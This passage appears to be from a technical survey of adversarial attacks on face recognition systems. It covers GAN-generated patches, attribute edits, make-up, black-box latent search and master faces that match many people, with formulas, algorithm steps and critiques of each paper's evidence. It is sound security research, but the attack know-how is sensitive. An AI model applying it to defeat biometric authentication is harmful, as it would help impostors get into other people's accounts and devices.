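Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, scaled to length one, and let $x_t$ be the photograph that the system compares with the attacker's image. In dodging, $x_t$ shows the attacker. In impersonation, it shows the target person. The squared distance between the embeddings is

$$D_f(x, x_t) = \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2^2$$

and the search over the style vector $w$ minimises one of two losses:

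$$L_{dodge} = -D_f(G(w), x_t) \qquad L_{imp} = D_f(G(w), x_t)$$

Many papers use cosine similarity instead of $D_f$. For vectors of length one, $D_f = 2 - 2\cos(f(x), f(x_t))$, so minimizing $D_f$ is equivalent to maximizing cosine similarity. FaceNet's published threshold of 1.242 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.379.

Neither loss contains the threshold, so the search can continue after the system has made its error, as HRFA's did. This helps an attacker who can't see the victim model, because an image well past the threshold on one model is more likely to fool a different one. The losses also don't measure whether the picture still looks like the attacker, so each method needs its own restriction on how the face may change.

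### Why a face generator can help an attack transfer

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, studied how well adversarial patches made using a substitute model transfer to a hidden one. These patches alter only one region of the face, such as the area of an eyeglass frame, but may alter it strongly. Xiao and colleagues found two signs that patches made by changing pixels overfit the substitute.

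One sign was that the starting point mattered too much. Starting the search from the target's face instead of the attacker's raised impersonation success on a hidden model from 36.75% to 49.75%. The other sign was that loosening the limit on how far each pixel value could change raised success on hidden models only until the limit reached about 40 on a scale of 255, after which success fell. A looser limit always gives the search more ways to fool the substitute, so the fall suggests that the search was finding patterns that only the substitute responded to.

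Their solution, GenAP (short for "generative adversarial patch"), takes the content of the patch from a face generator:

$$x = x_s \odot (1 - M) + G(w) \odot M$$

Here $x_s$ is the attacker's photograph, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. StyleGAN generates a whole face, but only the part inside the patch goes into the combined picture. The search changes the latent code until this picture fools the substitute model.

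Xiao and colleagues reasoned that all face recognition models learn to use facial features, so a patch made of such features should affect different models in similar ways. The mask also limits the generator's changes to the patch, so the rest of the image remains the attacker's own photograph. The patch is visible, however, and the experiments did not test how suspicious it looks to people.

### Transfer between ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet

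The team tested GenAP on FaceNet and two later networks, ArcFace and CosFace, whose training separates different people's embeddings by a margin. For both dodging and impersonation, they used 400 pairs of photographs from CelebA-HQ and another 400 from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Each dodging pair showed the same person in two photographs, which is closer to real use than HRFA's comparison of a face with its own source.

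Each model's threshold was the value that gave the highest accuracy on 6,000 LFW pairs, half of them pairs of different people. Xiao and colleagues don't report a false accept rate, but all three models were over 99% accurate, so each made fewer than 60 errors. Even if every error was a false accept, the rate on the 3,000 pairs of different people was below 2%. The thresholds could still have been far looser than one set for the false accept rate of one in a million that NIST uses for border checks.

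In white-box tests on CelebA-HQ with an eyeglass-frame patch, dodging succeeded 99.75% of the time against each model. Impersonation succeeded every time against ArcFace and CosFace and 90.25% of the time against FaceNet. The table shows how well the attacks transferred, next to the best result from any of the team's pixel patches.

| Substitute → hidden model | Dodging, pixel patch | Dodging, GenAP | Impersonation, pixel patch | Impersonation, GenAP |
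|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → CosFace | 29.75% | 61.00% | 49.75% | 58.25% |
| ArcFace → FaceNet | 70.50% | 93.75% | 34.25% | 46.25% |
| CosFace → ArcFace | 4.75% | 53.75% | 52.50% | 65.75% |
| CosFace → FaceNet | 69.50% | 95.50% | 41.75% | 52.50% |
| FaceNet → ArcFace | 2.50% | 35.75% | 30.00% | 27.50% |
| FaceNet → CosFace | 21.00% | 34.75% | 33.00% | 24.50% |

GenAP improved dodging in all six cases. Some of the failed matches may have occurred just because the patch covered part of the face. This effect must be small for ArcFace, since pixel patches of the same shape made it fail on fewer than 5% of pairs. FaceNet failed on 94 to 96% of pairs with GenAP, but it already failed on about 70% with pixel patches, so the generator accounts for less of its failure rate.

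One baseline for impersonation involves no search and pastes the eyeglass region of the target's photograph onto the attacker. It fooled ArcFace 47.25% of the time, CosFace 37.00% and FaceNet 30.00%. GenAP beat these rates by 16.25 to 22.5 percentage points when the substitute was ArcFace or CosFace, but did worse than pasting when the substitute was FaceNet. The generator therefore cannot make up for a substitute whose embeddings differ too much from the victim's.

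The rates on LFW were mostly lower, and GenAP's impersonation attacks transferred 24 to 54% of the time. Impersonation was also harder in identification, where the altered face had to be closer to the target than to anyone else in a gallery of 400 people. In that test, attacks computed on ArcFace succeeded 34.25% of the time on CosFace and 27.50% on FaceNet. The patches also fooled two commercial face comparison services, far more often in dodging (80% and 99% for patches computed on ArcFace) than in impersonation (34% and 17%).

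A small physical test gave weaker evidence. One volunteer wore printed eyeglass frames designed to impersonate three people, and the team measured the similarity to each target in 100 video frames. The average similarity was higher than with pixel patches in five of six comparisons. But the FaceNet averages were 0.23, 0.25 and 0.33, all below 0.379, the value that corresponds to FaceNet's published threshold. The tested copy of FaceNet had its own threshold, so this comparison is only a rough guide to whether the volunteer would have passed.

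### Which generator and which latent space

Xiao and colleagues then varied the generator and the space the attack searched. All attacks in the next table attempted impersonation on CelebA-HQ, with ArcFace as the substitute model and the same patch shape and thresholds as before.

| Generator | What the search changed | ArcFace (white-box) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, untrained | $\mathcal{W}^+$ and noise | 26.25% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
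| StyleGAN2, trained on cars | $\mathcal{W}^+$ and noise | 98.50% | 9.50% | 10.75% |
| ProGAN, trained on faces | Its only latent space | 67.50% | 23.75% | 21.25% |
| StyleGAN, trained on faces | $\mathcal{W}^+$ and noise | 100% | 55.00% | 42.50% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | $\mathcal{W}^+$ and noise | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | $\mathcal{W}^+$ | 100% | 57.50% | 46.25% |
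| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | $\mathcal{W}$ | 95.75% | 47.75% | 38.25% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | $\mathcal{Z}$ | 41.75% | 11.25% | 8.00% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | Noise | 20.75% | 5.00% | 4.50% |

The car generator provides the best evidence for the team's explanation of transfer. Its patches fooled the substitute model almost every time, so the search had enough freedom to find effective patches, but they rarely fooled the other models. Changing only the training pictures from cars to faces raised success on CosFace from 9.50% to 58.25%, which means facial content evidently matters for transfer.

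Patches from ProGAN, the face generator that preceded StyleGAN, showed facial features but often failed to fool even the substitute. The team suggested that StyleGAN's style-based design makes effective patches easier to find. The last rows of the table support a more specific explanation, that the advantage comes from searching in $\mathcal{W}$. StyleGAN2 did even worse than ProGAN when the search was in $\mathcal{Z}$, so a better generator alone doesn't explain the difference. $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\mathcal{W}$ both have 512 dimensions, yet white-box success rose from 41.75% in $\mathcal{Z}$ to 95.75% in $\mathcal{W}$. ProGAN probably did poorly because it has no equivalent of $\mathcal{W}$, with its straighter directions.

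Searching the noise inputs as well as $\mathcal{W}^+$ barely helped. An attack can therefore search only $\mathcal{W}^+$, which also avoids the kind of fine pixel detail that filters remove.

### Editing attributes instead of a patch

*Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) spreads the change over the whole face. The attack starts from known directions in StyleGAN's latent space, each of which changes one attribute, such as facial hair, and adds a learned adversarial shift to each direction. At every step it updates the attribute that brings the face's embedding closest to the target's. A second loss keeps the shifts small, and the attack rebalances the two losses as it runs.

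The Adv-Attribute paper paired 100 attackers with 10 targets in each of two face datasets, computed each impersonation on two models and tested it on a third. Adv-Attribute succeeded 44 to 46% of the time against the IR152 model, about 50% against MobileFace and 32% against FaceNet. PGD succeeded at most 30% of the time against any of them. Most of the gain came from editing attributes, since removing either the rule for choosing them or the automatic balance between losses lowered success by less than four percentage points.

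These rates depend on each model's threshold, so they can be used to compare methods within this experiment but not across papers. On CelebA-HQ, for example, Jia and colleagues found that GenAP fooled FaceNet 15.8% of the time, whereas Xiao and colleagues had reported 46 to 53% with ArcFace or CosFace as the substitute. The two teams used different substitutes and pairs, and probably different thresholds. Setting the threshold by a fixed false accept rate, as StyleAT did in 2026, would remove one of these differences. *Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023), a later patch attack, reports better transfer than both GenAP and Adv-Attribute.

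Other researchers offer the same kind of attack as a privacy tool for people who post photographs online. *CLIP2Protect* (2023) argues that these users need dodging, because their photographs should not match one another, whereas most earlier tools aimed at impersonation. *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (2024) reports a 25% improvement in transfer over existing methods. It also reports that $\mathcal{W}^+$ has limitations for this purpose, although it was one of GenAP's best spaces.

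In *StyleAdv*, Le and Carlsson (2024) combined user-chosen edits with a latent search, and they report higher success and better image quality than earlier methods. Their results are hard to compare with transfer rates like GenAP's, for two reasons. The search uses one model's gradients but can also query the victim model a few times to decide when to stop, which should raise the success rate. One version also adds invisible noise to the photograph, so the latent search may not account for all of the success. The tool is meant to defeat automated matching while keeping the user recognisable to people.

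### Small changes of pose, age and glasses

*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) restricts the search much more tightly, to five directions in $\mathcal{W}$ that change pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. If $V$ is the matrix whose rows are these directions, the altered face is $G(w + V^{\top}\delta)$, so the search adjusts only the five numbers in $\delta$ instead of all 512 in $w$.

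Each direction has its own budget $\varepsilon_i$: 0.8 for smile, 0.2 for gender and 0.5 for each of the others. The limit applies to all five together:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\varepsilon_i}\right)^2 \leq 1$$

An attack that uses the full budget for eyeglasses therefore can't change anything else, and one that uses half the budget for each of four attributes also reaches the limit. The team chose the budgets by looking at many generated faces and judging how far each attribute could change before the face seemed to belong to someone else. No independent judges checked these judgments, and the team acknowledged that a tighter limit might be possible.

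The test used identification, so it had no verification threshold or false accept rate. StyleGAN generated 100,000 faces, each treated as a separate person, and the team attacked 5,000 of them with PGD in the five-dimensional space. A face counted as broken if the model matched its altered version to a different person's face instead of the original. PGD broke 15.1% of the faces for ArcFace, 23.1% for FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace and 29.0% for FaceNet trained on VGGFace2.

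These rates depend on how many other faces are available for a wrong match. Robust accuracy fell from around 85% with 5,000 people in the gallery to around 70% with a million. The limit on the size of the changes matters even more. ArcFace still recognised 98.3% of the faces when the limit was cut to a quarter, but only 4.1% when it was raised eightfold, though changes that large may well produce a different person.

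For all three models, the successful attacks used the largest share of their budget for eyeglasses and the smallest shares for smile and gender. Gender's small budget may partly explain its low rank, but smile ranked low despite having the largest budget. Glasses also make people harder for humans to recognise, as the team pointed out, so the models' sensitivity to them is not surprising in itself.

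The team also tried the FAB attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It eventually found a change that worked for all 5,000 faces, but only 3 to 13 of these changes, depending on the model, were within the size limit. PGD had succeeded on about 750 to 1,450 faces within the same limit. If the team had used only FAB, the models would have looked almost perfectly robust.

### What the certificate covers

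A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists, so Pérez and colleagues also derived a guarantee. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a model's answer on one image with its average answer over many randomly changed versions. Here the random changes $\epsilon$ act on the five attributes:

$$g(w, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)}\left[F(w + V^{\top}(p + \epsilon))\right]$$

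$F$ stands for the generator followed by the face recognition model, and $p$ is a deliberate change to the attributes. Suppose the smoothed model $g$ gives its preferred identity the probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$. Its answer then stays the same for every further change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta} \leq \frac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

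where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28. With random changes of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, no change shorter than 0.64 can then alter the answer.

The certificate is statistical because nobody can compute the average exactly. The team estimated it from 10,000 random versions of each of 500 faces, with a 0.1% chance of error. The average certified distance was 0.67 for ArcFace, and 0.58 and 0.53 for the two FaceNets. A ball containing every permitted change would need a radius of 0.8, because changes along the smile direction alone can be that large. The average certificate therefore does not cover the full region.

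A certificate gives a distance within which errors are impossible, and errors may or may not exist beyond it, so it doesn't support Pérez and colleagues' conclusion that stronger attacks could fool these models. Moreover, the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, whereas the PGD attacks targeted the original ones. The smoothed model takes a latent code as input, so applying it to an ordinary photograph would first require GAN inversion, which can change the face.

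The 2023 workshop version, *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, has the same figures. It lists further limitations: StyleGAN can produce artifacts, its training photographs are probably biased, and its attribute directions are not fully separate, so changing one attribute may also change another.

### One change that works across several photographs

A camera may capture a face from any angle, so an attack that works on only one picture is of little use in front of it. *ImU* (An, Yao and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for a single style change that would make several photographs of the same person, in different poses, match a chosen target. It restricts the search to changes within the normal variation of StyleGAN's style vectors, so that make-up could reproduce the result.

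Twelve people served as attackers. In white-box tests on six classifiers, trained on between about 2,600 and 10,600 people, the make-up attack succeeded nearly every time when the targets were the 20 people the classifier ranked as most similar to each attacker. When the targets included everyone the classifier was trained to recognize, average success fell to about 44%, compared with about 51% for an older attack with printed eyeglasses. These tests involved no verification threshold, because a classifier picks the most likely identity. The make-up attack also beat an earlier make-up method against four verification models, but the paper doesn't give the thresholds.

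Make-up students then reproduced some of the changes on real faces. In the published examples, the classifiers identified photographs of the made-up faces as the target person. One of these classifiers ran on a commercial service, with the provider's approval, and could identify only eight people. Because the examples are few and the targets were selected, they show that a physical attack is possible but not how often it would work.

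The team also asked 100 online participants whether an altered face showed the attacker or the target. All of them chose the attacker, so the search had not simply turned the attacker into the target. But the question offered only those two people, so it didn't test whether participants would still have accepted the altered face as the attacker if similar-looking strangers had also been options.

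Success also varied with skin colour. Against one classifier, dark-skinned attackers matched randomly chosen dark-skinned targets 98% of the time, compared with 54 to 63% for the other combinations of attacker and target skin colour. An and colleagues attributed the difference to the classifier's training data, in which only about 5% of people have dark skin.

### Large changes that FaceNet misses

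A face recognition model can also make the opposite error, in which the face changes greatly and the embedding hardly moves. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, named this attack after the statistical term for a false positive. If $f_1$ is the victim model and $f_2$ a human observer, the attack looks for an image $x'$ with

$$f_1(x') = f_1(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_2(x') \neq f_2(x)$$

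They attributed ordinary adversarial examples to features that the model uses but people ignore, and Type I examples to features that people use but the model ignores. Making a model less sensitive to small changes therefore doesn't fix the Type I problem and might make it worse.

With StyleGAN, the search starts from a code $z$ and looks for a distant code $z'$ whose face has nearly the same embedding:

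$$L(z') = k\,\|f_1(G(z')) - f_1(G(z))\|_2 + \max\{\varepsilon - \|z' - z\|_2^2,\ 0\}$$

The first term keeps the embedding in place. The second pushes the code away from its starting point until the squared distance reaches $\varepsilon$. Song and colleagues did the reverse, using a penalty to keep codes close. The weight $k$ balances the two terms.

The paper shows six examples, with FaceNet distances between 0.63 and 1.05. All are below the threshold of 1.242, so FaceNet would accept each pair as the same person. Tang and colleagues describe these as Euclidean distances, while Schroff and colleagues' threshold applies to squared distances, but the largest is still below the threshold when squared (1.10). As with HRFA, the threshold comes from a network trained on different data and is given without a false accept rate.

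Six examples show that such faces exist, but they don't give a success rate for StyleGAN. The search also couldn't control what changed, because it rewarded any distance in latent space. The paper's success rate of 69.8% on 1,000 faces is for a different generator, an autoencoder that made 64-by-64-pixel images. That version of the attack aimed to change a person's apparent gender while FaceNet still reported a match. Thirty people judged whether the result was a face and whether its gender had changed, which makes this one of the better-checked results among the face attacks.

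The team also used the autoencoder's images to test whether training against pixel changes helps. After retraining on PGD images, FaceNet classified only 14.0% of the Type I images correctly. Training on half of the Type I images raised accuracy on the other half to 55.4%. Both tests reused images made against the original FaceNet, so a new search against either retrained model could have produced more errors.

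## Searching StyleGAN without access to gradients

The face attacks described so far used gradients, either from the victim model or from a substitute model, in the hope that the attack would transfer. An attacker can also search StyleGAN's latent space using only a model's outputs. One such attack, Latent-HSJA, submits thousands of variants of one face to the victim model. A master-face search instead runs in advance on the attacker's own computer to find a single face that matches many people, so a few attempts on the real system may be enough.

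### Keeping the label while changing the face

Na and colleagues designed Latent-HSJA for an attacker who sees only the victim model's top label, with no confidence scores. They adapted it from HopSkipJump, a pixel attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020.

Suppose the attacker wants a picture that looks like Anna but that a classifier labels "Ben". HopSkipJump starts from Ben's photograph, which already has the wanted label, and moves it towards Anna's. Starting from Anna's photograph doesn't work well, because almost every small change leaves the label at "Anna", so the attacker can't tell which changes are getting closer to "Ben".

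Latent-HSJA does the same with latent codes. An encoder turns Anna's photograph into the code $w_{src}$ and Ben's into $w_{trg}$, both in $\mathcal{W}^+$. The search then looks for the code closest to Anna's that still produces a "Ben":

$$\min_{w} \|w - w_{src}\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(w)) = y_{trg}$$

It starts at $w = w_{trg}$ and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a straight line from the current code to Anna's. By repeated halving, find the point on it that is nearest to Anna's code and still gets the label "Ben". This point lies just inside the boundary between the two labels.
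2. Try small random changes $u_1, \dots, u_B$ to that code. Let $\varphi$ be $+1$ if the generated face keeps the label and $-1$ if it loses it. The average below approximates the direction that leads away from the boundary most directly:

$$v \approx \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \varphi(w + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

3. Take a step in the direction $v$, which makes room for another move towards Anna's code.

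The average in step 2 takes the place of the gradient. Each term costs one query, which is why the attack needs so many.

Like Čermák and Adam's attack on ImageNet classifiers, the search starts from a code that already produces the wrong answer and accepts only codes that keep it. This guarantees the 100% success rate that Na and colleagues report, so the more useful measure is how much the result looks like Anna after a given number of queries. The rate also excludes failures of the encoder, because the team tested only 100 photographs whose encoded copies the victim still labelled like the originals.

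### Likeness at a given number of queries

Na and colleagues mainly attacked a ResNet18 that they had trained to tell 307 celebrities apart. It labelled 87.8% of the validation photographs correctly. Fooling it is easier than fooling a verification system, because it has to give every face one of the 307 names and cannot reject a stranger. To show how much this helps, the team generated random faces with a StyleGAN trained on portraits from Flickr. In the first 1,000 faces, the classifier used 183 of the 307 names. After 80,000 faces, it had used 305, and for 200 of those it had been more than 90% confident at least once. An attacker could start from one of these faces and would not need a photograph of the celebrity they want to impersonate.

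The next table compares the two attacks on this classifier. Similarity is the score that a separate face recognition network gives the pair of faces, and higher is better. Perceptual distance (LPIPS) is similar to the perceptual loss used in GAN inversion, and lower is better.

| Queries | Similarity, Latent-HSJA | Similarity, HopSkipJump | Perceptual distance, Latent-HSJA | Perceptual distance, HopSkipJump |
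|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.665 | 0.538 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.719 | 0.569 | 0.119 | 0.287 |
| 5,000 | 0.797 | 0.728 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 20,000 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

With 500 queries, Latent-HSJA does much better than HopSkipJump. Its pictures are always faces, while HopSkipJump's still contain visible noise. HopSkipJump overtakes it on similarity by 10,000 queries and on both measures by 20,000, while Latent-HSJA hardly improves after 5,000. This is probably because the nearest face in latent space that the classifier labels "Ben" is visibly different from Anna's, whereas in pixel space a barely visible change is enough to fool the classifier. The pixel attack can therefore keep shrinking its changes long after the latent search stops improving. Na and colleagues suggest running the latent search first and then the pixel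 attack.

A second test, on a classifier that sorts faces by gender, gave similar results. At 500 queries, the perceptual distance was 0.066 for Latent-HSJA and 0.484 for HopSkipJump. At 20,000 queries, the two were almost equal on this measure, and HopSkipJump scored better on similarity.

The comparison favours Latent-HSJA because Na and colleagues scored its results against the encoder's copy of the source photograph, but scored HopSkipJump's against the photograph itself. Latent-HSJA's scores therefore leave out any likeness lost in encoding. No human judges looked at the faces, and Na and colleagues acknowledge that some results were unacceptable even though their codes were close to the source's.

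With the provider's permission, they also tried the attack on a commercial service that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. For five random pairs and about 20,000 queries, the average similarity was 0.694 and the average perceptual distance 0.125. On their own classifier, Latent-HSJA had reached that level with fewer than 1,000 queries. The test shows that the attack can work on such a service and that the likeness was considerably worse, but five pairs are too few to conclude more.

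### One face that matches many people

A system that protects a phone or bank account usually blocks a user after a few failed attempts, which rules out Latent-HSJA. A master face suits this situation better because the attacker searches for it beforehand, using a face recognition model and photographs of strangers, and needs no picture of the account's owner. The approach resembles a dictionary attack on passwords, in which the attacker tries the most common passwords first.

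Small phone sensors read only part of a fingerprint, and researchers had found partial prints that match many people. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks on Face Recognition* (2020) used StyleGAN to extend this idea to whole faces. "Wolf" is an older term in biometrics for someone who is unusually good at passing as other people. The search took less than a day on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

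Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, stated the goal as a coverage problem. Let $D$ be a set of photographs with one per person, $M(x)$ the embedding of image $x$, and $\theta$ the distance below which the system reports a match. The coverage of a code $z$ is the share of people that its face matches:

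$$C(z) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, d(M(G(z)), M(x)) < \theta \,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Gradients would be of little use even to an attacker who had them, because a tiny change to $z$ normally leaves the number of matches unchanged. The gradient of $C$ is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the count jumps when one more person crosses the threshold.

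To judge a coverage figure, one needs to know what a face would achieve by luck. LFW, the usual set of test photographs, contains 5,749 people. At a false accept rate of 0.001, a face should match

$$0.001 \times 5{,}749 \approx 6$$

of them on average, or 0.1%. Nine random faces should match at most 52 people, or 0.9%, and slightly fewer if some of their matches overlap.

### Evolutionary search

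The standard way to maximise such a count is an evolution strategy, which needs only a ranking of the candidates. The best-known one is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In each round it draws a small population of codes from a normal distribution, generates a face from each and ranks the codes by coverage. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best codes and stretches the distribution along the directions that improved coverage.

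A matrix describes the shape of the distribution. For codes of 512 numbers, it has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 separate entries, which is a lot to learn from populations of about 20 codes. LM-MA-ES, a limited-memory variant, stores a much smaller summary of the shape and works better in so many dimensions.

*Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022), an extended version of the 2021 paper, compares eleven search methods. The method it proposes adds a learned filter to LM-MA-ES. During the search, a small neural network learns to predict from a code alone whether its face will rank among the best 5% of recent candidates. The search then draws 1,000 codes per round instead of 22, and the filter picks 22 promising ones. Only these go through the slow steps of generating the face and using the recognition model to compare it with everyone in $D$.

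Friedlander and colleagues ran each method five times, with 26,400 faces per run. They fitted the faces to 4,038 people from LFW, kept the face from the five runs that matched the most of these people, and tested it on the remaining 1,711. The table shows the share of those 1,711 people that the face matched, for three recognition models.

| Search method | Dlib | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
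| Random search | 4.7% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| CMA-ES | 16.3% | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| LM-MA-ES | 18.0% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| LM-MA-ES with learned filter | 21.6% | 16.6% | 17.6% |

The widely repeated result that one face can match over 20% of people comes from Dlib, where the figure was 21.6%. For that model, the team used the developer's recommended threshold and did not report the false accept rate. They set the thresholds for FaceNet and SphereFace to a false accept rate of about 0.001. With those two models, one face still matched about 17% of people, roughly 170 times that rate. The filter made a clear difference only for Dlib.

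Random search keeps the best of 132,000 random faces, and for FaceNet that face matched 9.9% of people, about 100 times the chance rate. The false accept rate is an average over many faces, so a low rate doesn't rule out a few faces that each match a very large number of people. For FaceNet, the face found by evolution matched less than twice as many people as the one found by random search.

### From one face to nine

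An attacker with several attempts wants faces that match different people. Friedlander and colleagues choose these faces greedily. They find one master face, remove everyone it matches from $D$, and search again among the people who are left, so each new face is scored only on people the earlier ones didn't match.

They chose nine faces because of an experiment with Dlib's embeddings. A clustering algorithm found nine centres in the embedding space that together were close enough to match 91.6% of the people in LFW. But an attacker has to present a face, so the team trained a network to turn the centres into pictures. Dlib's detector recognised only two of the pictures as faces, and the best one matched about 2% of people. Searching StyleGAN's latent space avoids this problem because nearly everything the generator produces is a face.

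The table gives the coverage of nine faces found with the learned filter. The second dataset, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. The team drew a sample from it in proportion to the world's population. The "chance" columns give nine times the false accept rate, the most coverage that nine random faces should achieve on average.

| Recognition model | LFW, same people as in the search | Chance, at most | RFW, unseen people | Chance, at most |
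|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 63.9% | Not known | 84.8% | 36% |
| FaceNet | 43.8% | 0.9% | 70.0% | 36% |
| SphereFace | 44.2% | 0.9% | 70.0% | 36% |
| MagFace | 8.6% | 0.9% | 14.7% | 3.6% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 6.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 6.4% | 0.9% | 6.9% | 2.7% |

The claim that nine faces cover 6 to 60% of people comes from the LFW column. The search had access to all 5,749 of those people, so these rates measure how well nine faces can fit a known group and probably overstate how many strangers the faces would match. The RFW column measures coverage of unseen people, but at much looser thresholds. The team set those thresholds where the false accept rate equals the rate of wrongly rejected genuine pairs, which was about 4% for the three older models and 0.3 to 0.4% for the newer ones. FaceNet's 70.0% is less impressive given a chance rate of up to 36%.

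The models in the first three rows are also much weaker than those below them. Shmelkin and colleagues tested only those three, and the 2022 version added MagFace and the two ElasticFace models. Friedlander and colleagues attribute Dlib's high coverage to its small embeddings, which have 128 numbers where the other models' have 512. But FaceNet and MagFace both use 512, so embedding size can't explain the gap between them. More likely, the newer models' training data and stricter training losses keep different people farther apart. The newer models' weak spots are also less consistent across groups of people. For ElasticFace-Arc, coverage on RFW fell from 13.2% of the people used in the search to 6.2% of unseen people, while for FaceNet it fell only from 72.6% to 70.0%.

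The attack also works without StyleGAN. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* used FaceNet's gradients to alter the pixels of an ordinary photograph. Nine altered copies, which a casual observer would take for the same picture, matched 57 to 59% of the people, compared with 43.8% for the nine StyleGAN faces. The weakness evidently lies in how FaceNet arranges its embeddings, and a generator is one way to exploit it.

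### Crowded regions of the embedding space

Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation for master faces in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. A recognition model spreads people unevenly over its embedding space, placing many different people close together in some regions. A face that lands in one of these regions matches many of them at once.

The team ran CMA-ES in eight set-ups, with one or two recognition models and one or two sets of photographs. The search maximised the average similarity to everyone in the set rather than the number of matches. All eight master faces were male. Four were elderly, two were middle-aged and two were boys. The photographs used to train the recognition models included few children and few old people, so the models had few examples from which to learn to tell them apart. Fewer than a quarter of the people in the two sets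 used for the search were women. When the team searched with only women's photographs, the master faces were female, which supports the idea that the search settles where the model places many of the people in the search set close together.

Friedlander and colleagues likewise found that their LFW master faces tended to look old, and suggested that elderly white men vary less in that dataset, so one face matches more of them. Nguyen and colleagues also mapped the embedding spaces and found the master faces in dense areas. The maps reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which can create or hide clusters, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment with women's faces.

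When the attacker used the same recognition model as the target, one master face matched 34.7% of unseen people in LFW, compared with that model's normal false accept rate of 3.3%. Against a model trained on more data, the best result was 8.1%, compared with a normal rate of 0.3%. Both thresholds are looser than one set for a false accept rate of 0.001, and the first allows more than 30 times as many false accepts.

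The team also printed two master faces or displayed them on a laptop screen, and photographed them with a phone and a camera. In 19 of 24 tests, the photograph still matched more people than normal. Match rates ranged from 8.0% to 20.5%, compared with normal rates of about 10%. None of the systems had a detector for printed or displayed faces. The test shows that a master face can still match more people than normal after being printed and photographed, though the test used a threshold that few secure systems would use.

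### Whether master faces work on other models

An attacker often doesn't know which recognition model the target uses. Nguyen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the master face matched a larger share of people than the model's normal false accept rate. When they fitted the face to one model and one set of photographs, 16 of 36 attacks succeeded on models with the same design and training data, compared with 3 of 72 on models where both differed. Fitting one face to two models at once could work, but fitting it to two sets of photographs usually gave good results on only one of them.

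Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, argued that the danger had been overstated. They said earlier papers had used old recognition models and small test sets, and had mostly tested each face on the model it was fitted to. They tested the master faces published by Nguyen's and Shmelkin's teams on six models from 2019 to 2021, including ArcFace, MagFace and ElasticFace, using over 50,000 photographs from LFW and two other datasets.

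At a false accept rate of 0.001, the average master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people, compared with 17 to 22% in the 2021 paper. A person counted as matched if any of their photographs matched, so people with several photographs were more likely to be matched by chance. The share of LFW photographs matched was at most 0.06%, below the 0.1% expected by chance. The similarity scores of master faces also looked much like those between strangers.

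The LFW result is the most informative because both teams had used large parts of LFW in their searches. Once the recognition model changed, the faces failed even on people they had been fitted to, so the model matters more than the people. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' counts. It doesn't contradict the 2021 paper, which never claimed that its faces would work on other models. Friedlander and colleagues also accept that transfer is limited.

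Terhörst and colleagues did not search for master faces for the newer models, so their experiment does not show whether any exist. Friedlander and colleagues did search, and the nine faces they fitted to MagFace and the ElasticFace models matched 6 to 9% of LFW at the same false accept rate of about 0.001. That is at least seven times the chance rate, but the people matched had been part of the search.

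### The capacity argument

Terhörst and colleagues also argued from geometry that master faces should become useless as recognition improves. Embeddings of length one are points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Let $r$ be the largest distance that counts as a match. Now assume perfect separation, so that any two people are more than $r$ apart. The argument compares two numbers:

- The capacity $N(r, d)$ is the largest number of people who fit on the sphere under this assumption.
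- The maximum coverage $\bar{N}(r, d)$ is the largest number of them who can lie within $r$ of a single master face while staying more than $r$ from each other.

The best possible master face then matches the share

$$\eta(r, d) = \frac{\bar{N}(r, d)}{N(r, d)}$$

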